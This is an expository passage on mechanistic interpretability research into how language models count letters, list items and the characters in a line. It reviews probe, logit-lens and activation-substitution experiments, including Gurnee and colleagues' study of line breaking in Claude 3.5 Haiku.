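Researchers have tried such interventions on lists of words. Venkatesh repeated "apple" ten times in a prompt and asked for the count. Llama-3.2-1B answers 8 and Llama-3.2-3B answers 14. In the larger model, the logit lens shows 10 as the top-ranked answer after layers 24 and 25, until the feed-forward part of layer 26 returns 14 to the top. This pattern fits suppression, although it comes from a single prompt. In the smaller model, the feed-forward part of layer 14 replaces 12 with 8, so the right answer was not ranked first beforehand. Venkatesh reports that switching off the responsible part changes the wrong answer, which shows that this part affects the output but not that the model had already computed the right answer.

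His probes recovered the count almost perfectly from layer 1 of Llama-3.2-1B onwards. But each repetition of the word is one token, so the count rises with prompt length, and the probes may have detected length rather than the count. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly for ten repetitions, so their late layers do not always suppress counts.

*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models of 14 to 72 billion parameters could count the items in lists of 3 to 15 items. It included controls that the letter-counting study lacks. For lists of common words that a model had counted wrongly, linear probes identified the true count 85% to 96% of the time. With shuffled labels, accuracy was about 7%, and always choosing the most common count would have scored 11% to 26%. Probes trained to predict the model's own wrong answer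 reached 40% to 76%. So in this task, the hidden state contains information about the true count that the model's answer does not reflect.

Their intervention, however, counts against the view that the component only suppresses correct answers. They multiplied the output of this late feed-forward component by −0.5, which reverses its effect and halves its strength. On lists of odd length that the models had miscounted, this corrected 20% of held-out errors in Qwen2.5-32B and 25% in Qwen2.5-14B, but only 5.5% in Gemma-2-27B, which makes similar mistakes. In a broader test on Qwen, the same change corrected 84 answers but spoiled 182, and it should not have spoiled so many if the component only suppressed correct answers.

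Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, argues instead that the hidden state contains the count, but in directions that the output matrix does not use. He found cosine similarities of at most 0.032 between the directions his probes used for counts and the output matrix's rows for digits, and the average was no higher than for random directions. On this account, no layer has to suppress anything. The count hardly affects the score for each digit, so other influences, such as a tendency to answer "1", determine the answer.

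In a letter-counting test that allowed only the digits 1 to 9 as answers, Qwen3-8B was right 49.3% of the time. A probe on its hidden states was right 96.8% of the time, and the model reached 98.0% after Garcia retrained the nine rows of the output matrix for those digits. With everything else frozen, retraining these rows is the same as training a linear probe on the last hidden state, so the 98.0% adds little to the 96.8%, though Garcia regards it as confirmation that the rows were at fault. The 98.0% does suggest that the model's late layers don't erase the information, which is still readable after the last layer.

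### Counting the characters in a line

Letter counting can be compared with line breaking, a task in which a model counts well. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to infer the width from earlier lines. By the third line, it usually predicts breaks in the right places.

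One prompt from Gurnee and colleagues has a line limit of 50 characters and ends with the unfinished line *element with atomic number 13, also called*, which is 42 characters long. The next word, "aluminum", would bring it to 51 with the space, so the model should start a new line. In a second prompt, the atomic number is 50 and the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to only 46 characters.

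The model needs to estimate how many characters the line already has, how many it may have and how long the next word is. This requires only the lengths of the tokens, which are encoded in their embeddings, and not which letters the words contain. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all tokens of each length from 1 to 14 characters, the averages lay roughly on a circle with a wave in it.

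Attention heads in the first layer turn these lengths into a running count of characters. For the first few tokens of a line, each head attends to the last line break, and after that it spreads its attention over recent tokens. This roughly measures how many tokens the line has so far. The head's output corresponds to that number times the average token length of about 4 characters, with a correction if the tokens are longer or shorter than average. Different heads cover different stretches of the line, and their outputs add up. The summed output of five first-layer heads predicts the true count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect. With 11 heads from the first two layers, $R^2$ rises to 0.97.

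### A curve that looks like a line to a probe

A linear probe on the hidden state after these early layers predicts the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisted curve rather than a straight line. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation among them. The linear probe presumably succeeds because the curve also advances in one overall direction, as a spiral staircase gains height.

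One advantage of the curve over a straight line is resolution. To keep 41 and 42 apart on a straight line that runs to 150, the model would need very long vectors for the high counts, whereas a curve can bend back and forth within a small space.

The other advantage is that an attention head can compare two counts by rotating one curve against the other. At each line break, the model stores the width of the line on a similar curve. In a simplified version with two dimensions, let the current count $i$ lie on a circle at the angle $\theta i$ and the line width $k$ at the angle $\theta k$. If the head's weights rotate the count by $\theta\varepsilon$, the attention score is proportional to

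$$\cos\big(\theta\,(k - i - \varepsilon)\big)$$

This is highest when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the line width. If the model stored the two counts as single numbers, the head could only multiply them, and their product $ik$ has no peak near the end of the line. Gurnee and colleagues found several such heads with different values of $\varepsilon$. One responds similarly to 5 and to 17 remaining characters, but the heads together distinguish the two.

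Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can therefore separate hidden states where the word fits from those where it does not. A boundary that Gurnee and colleagues derived from average states had an AUC of 0.91 on real text, meaning that it ranked a random place that needed a line break above a random place that did not 91% of the time.

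### How feature analysis guided the probes

Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand the mechanism with only probes and patching, and made little progress. They had not separated the current count from the line width, did not expect the width to be represented only at line breaks, and started with probes for a single direction.

They made progress by using a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, which had learned 10 million features without labels. Ten of these features are each active over a range of character counts, such as 35 to 55, and the ranges widen as the count grows. At most counts, two neighbouring features are active together, which suggested that each feature covers part of a continuous curve. Other features respond to the length of single tokens. Some common tokens activate none of these, possibly because of absorption, the problem that Chanin and colleagues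 found with first letters.

The features' roles became clear only after Gurnee and colleagues removed all line breaks from ordinary prose and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters. In the rewrapped text, the same word appears at many places in a line, so a probe cannot infer the character count from the word alone. The researchers then trained probes to choose among all 150 counts. The probes were typically off by 5 characters, which suggests that the model's count is approximate.

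### Changing the count

Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the count. They first deleted the dimensions that hold it from one early layer. As a baseline, they deleted the same number of random dimensions instead. Deleting the count dimensions made the model's predictions much worse where the next token was a line break but hardly changed them elsewhere, so the deletion is unlikely to have just disrupted the model in general.

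They also set the count to values of their choice. Let $\mu_c$ be the average hidden state at count $c$. At the end of the aluminum prompt, where the true count is 42, they replaced the hidden state $h$ with

$$h' = h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

and made a corresponding change at the token before it, in three adjacent early layers. As $c$ changed, so did the model's prediction of a line break, even when they altered only the six dimensions of the curve. The same kind of substitution worked for the number of remaining characters. These experiments used a single prompt, but they are more specific than deletion, because the output followed the count that the researchers had inserted.

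Some of the counting heads also attend to the string "@@", which separates sections in files that record changes to code. In a further test, Gurnee and colleagues inserted this string into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads then attended to both "@@" and the previous line break, and the model's probability of starting a new line fell sharply from 0.79. Most of the 180 other two-character strings tested had only a moderate effect. The most disruptive were mostly related to code, and strings that drew more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt the prediction more.

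The model may count characters in a line so much better than smaller models count letters in a word because text with fixed line widths is common in training data. An earlier study found signs that even a Pythia model with 70 million parameters can count characters in a line. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* applied the same line-wrapping test to open models and found that size alone does not determine how well they predict line breaks.

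The substitution experiment could be repeated for letters. In a prompt that asks for the number of *p*'s, an experimenter could subtract the average hidden state for words with one *p*, add the average for words with two, and see whether the answer changes from "1" to "2". The two sets of words would need to match in length so that the swap changed only the count. If the model kept answering "1" no matter which count the experimenter inserted or at which layer, that would be good evidence that it does not use the count a probe can read, but it would not show that any layer suppresses that count.
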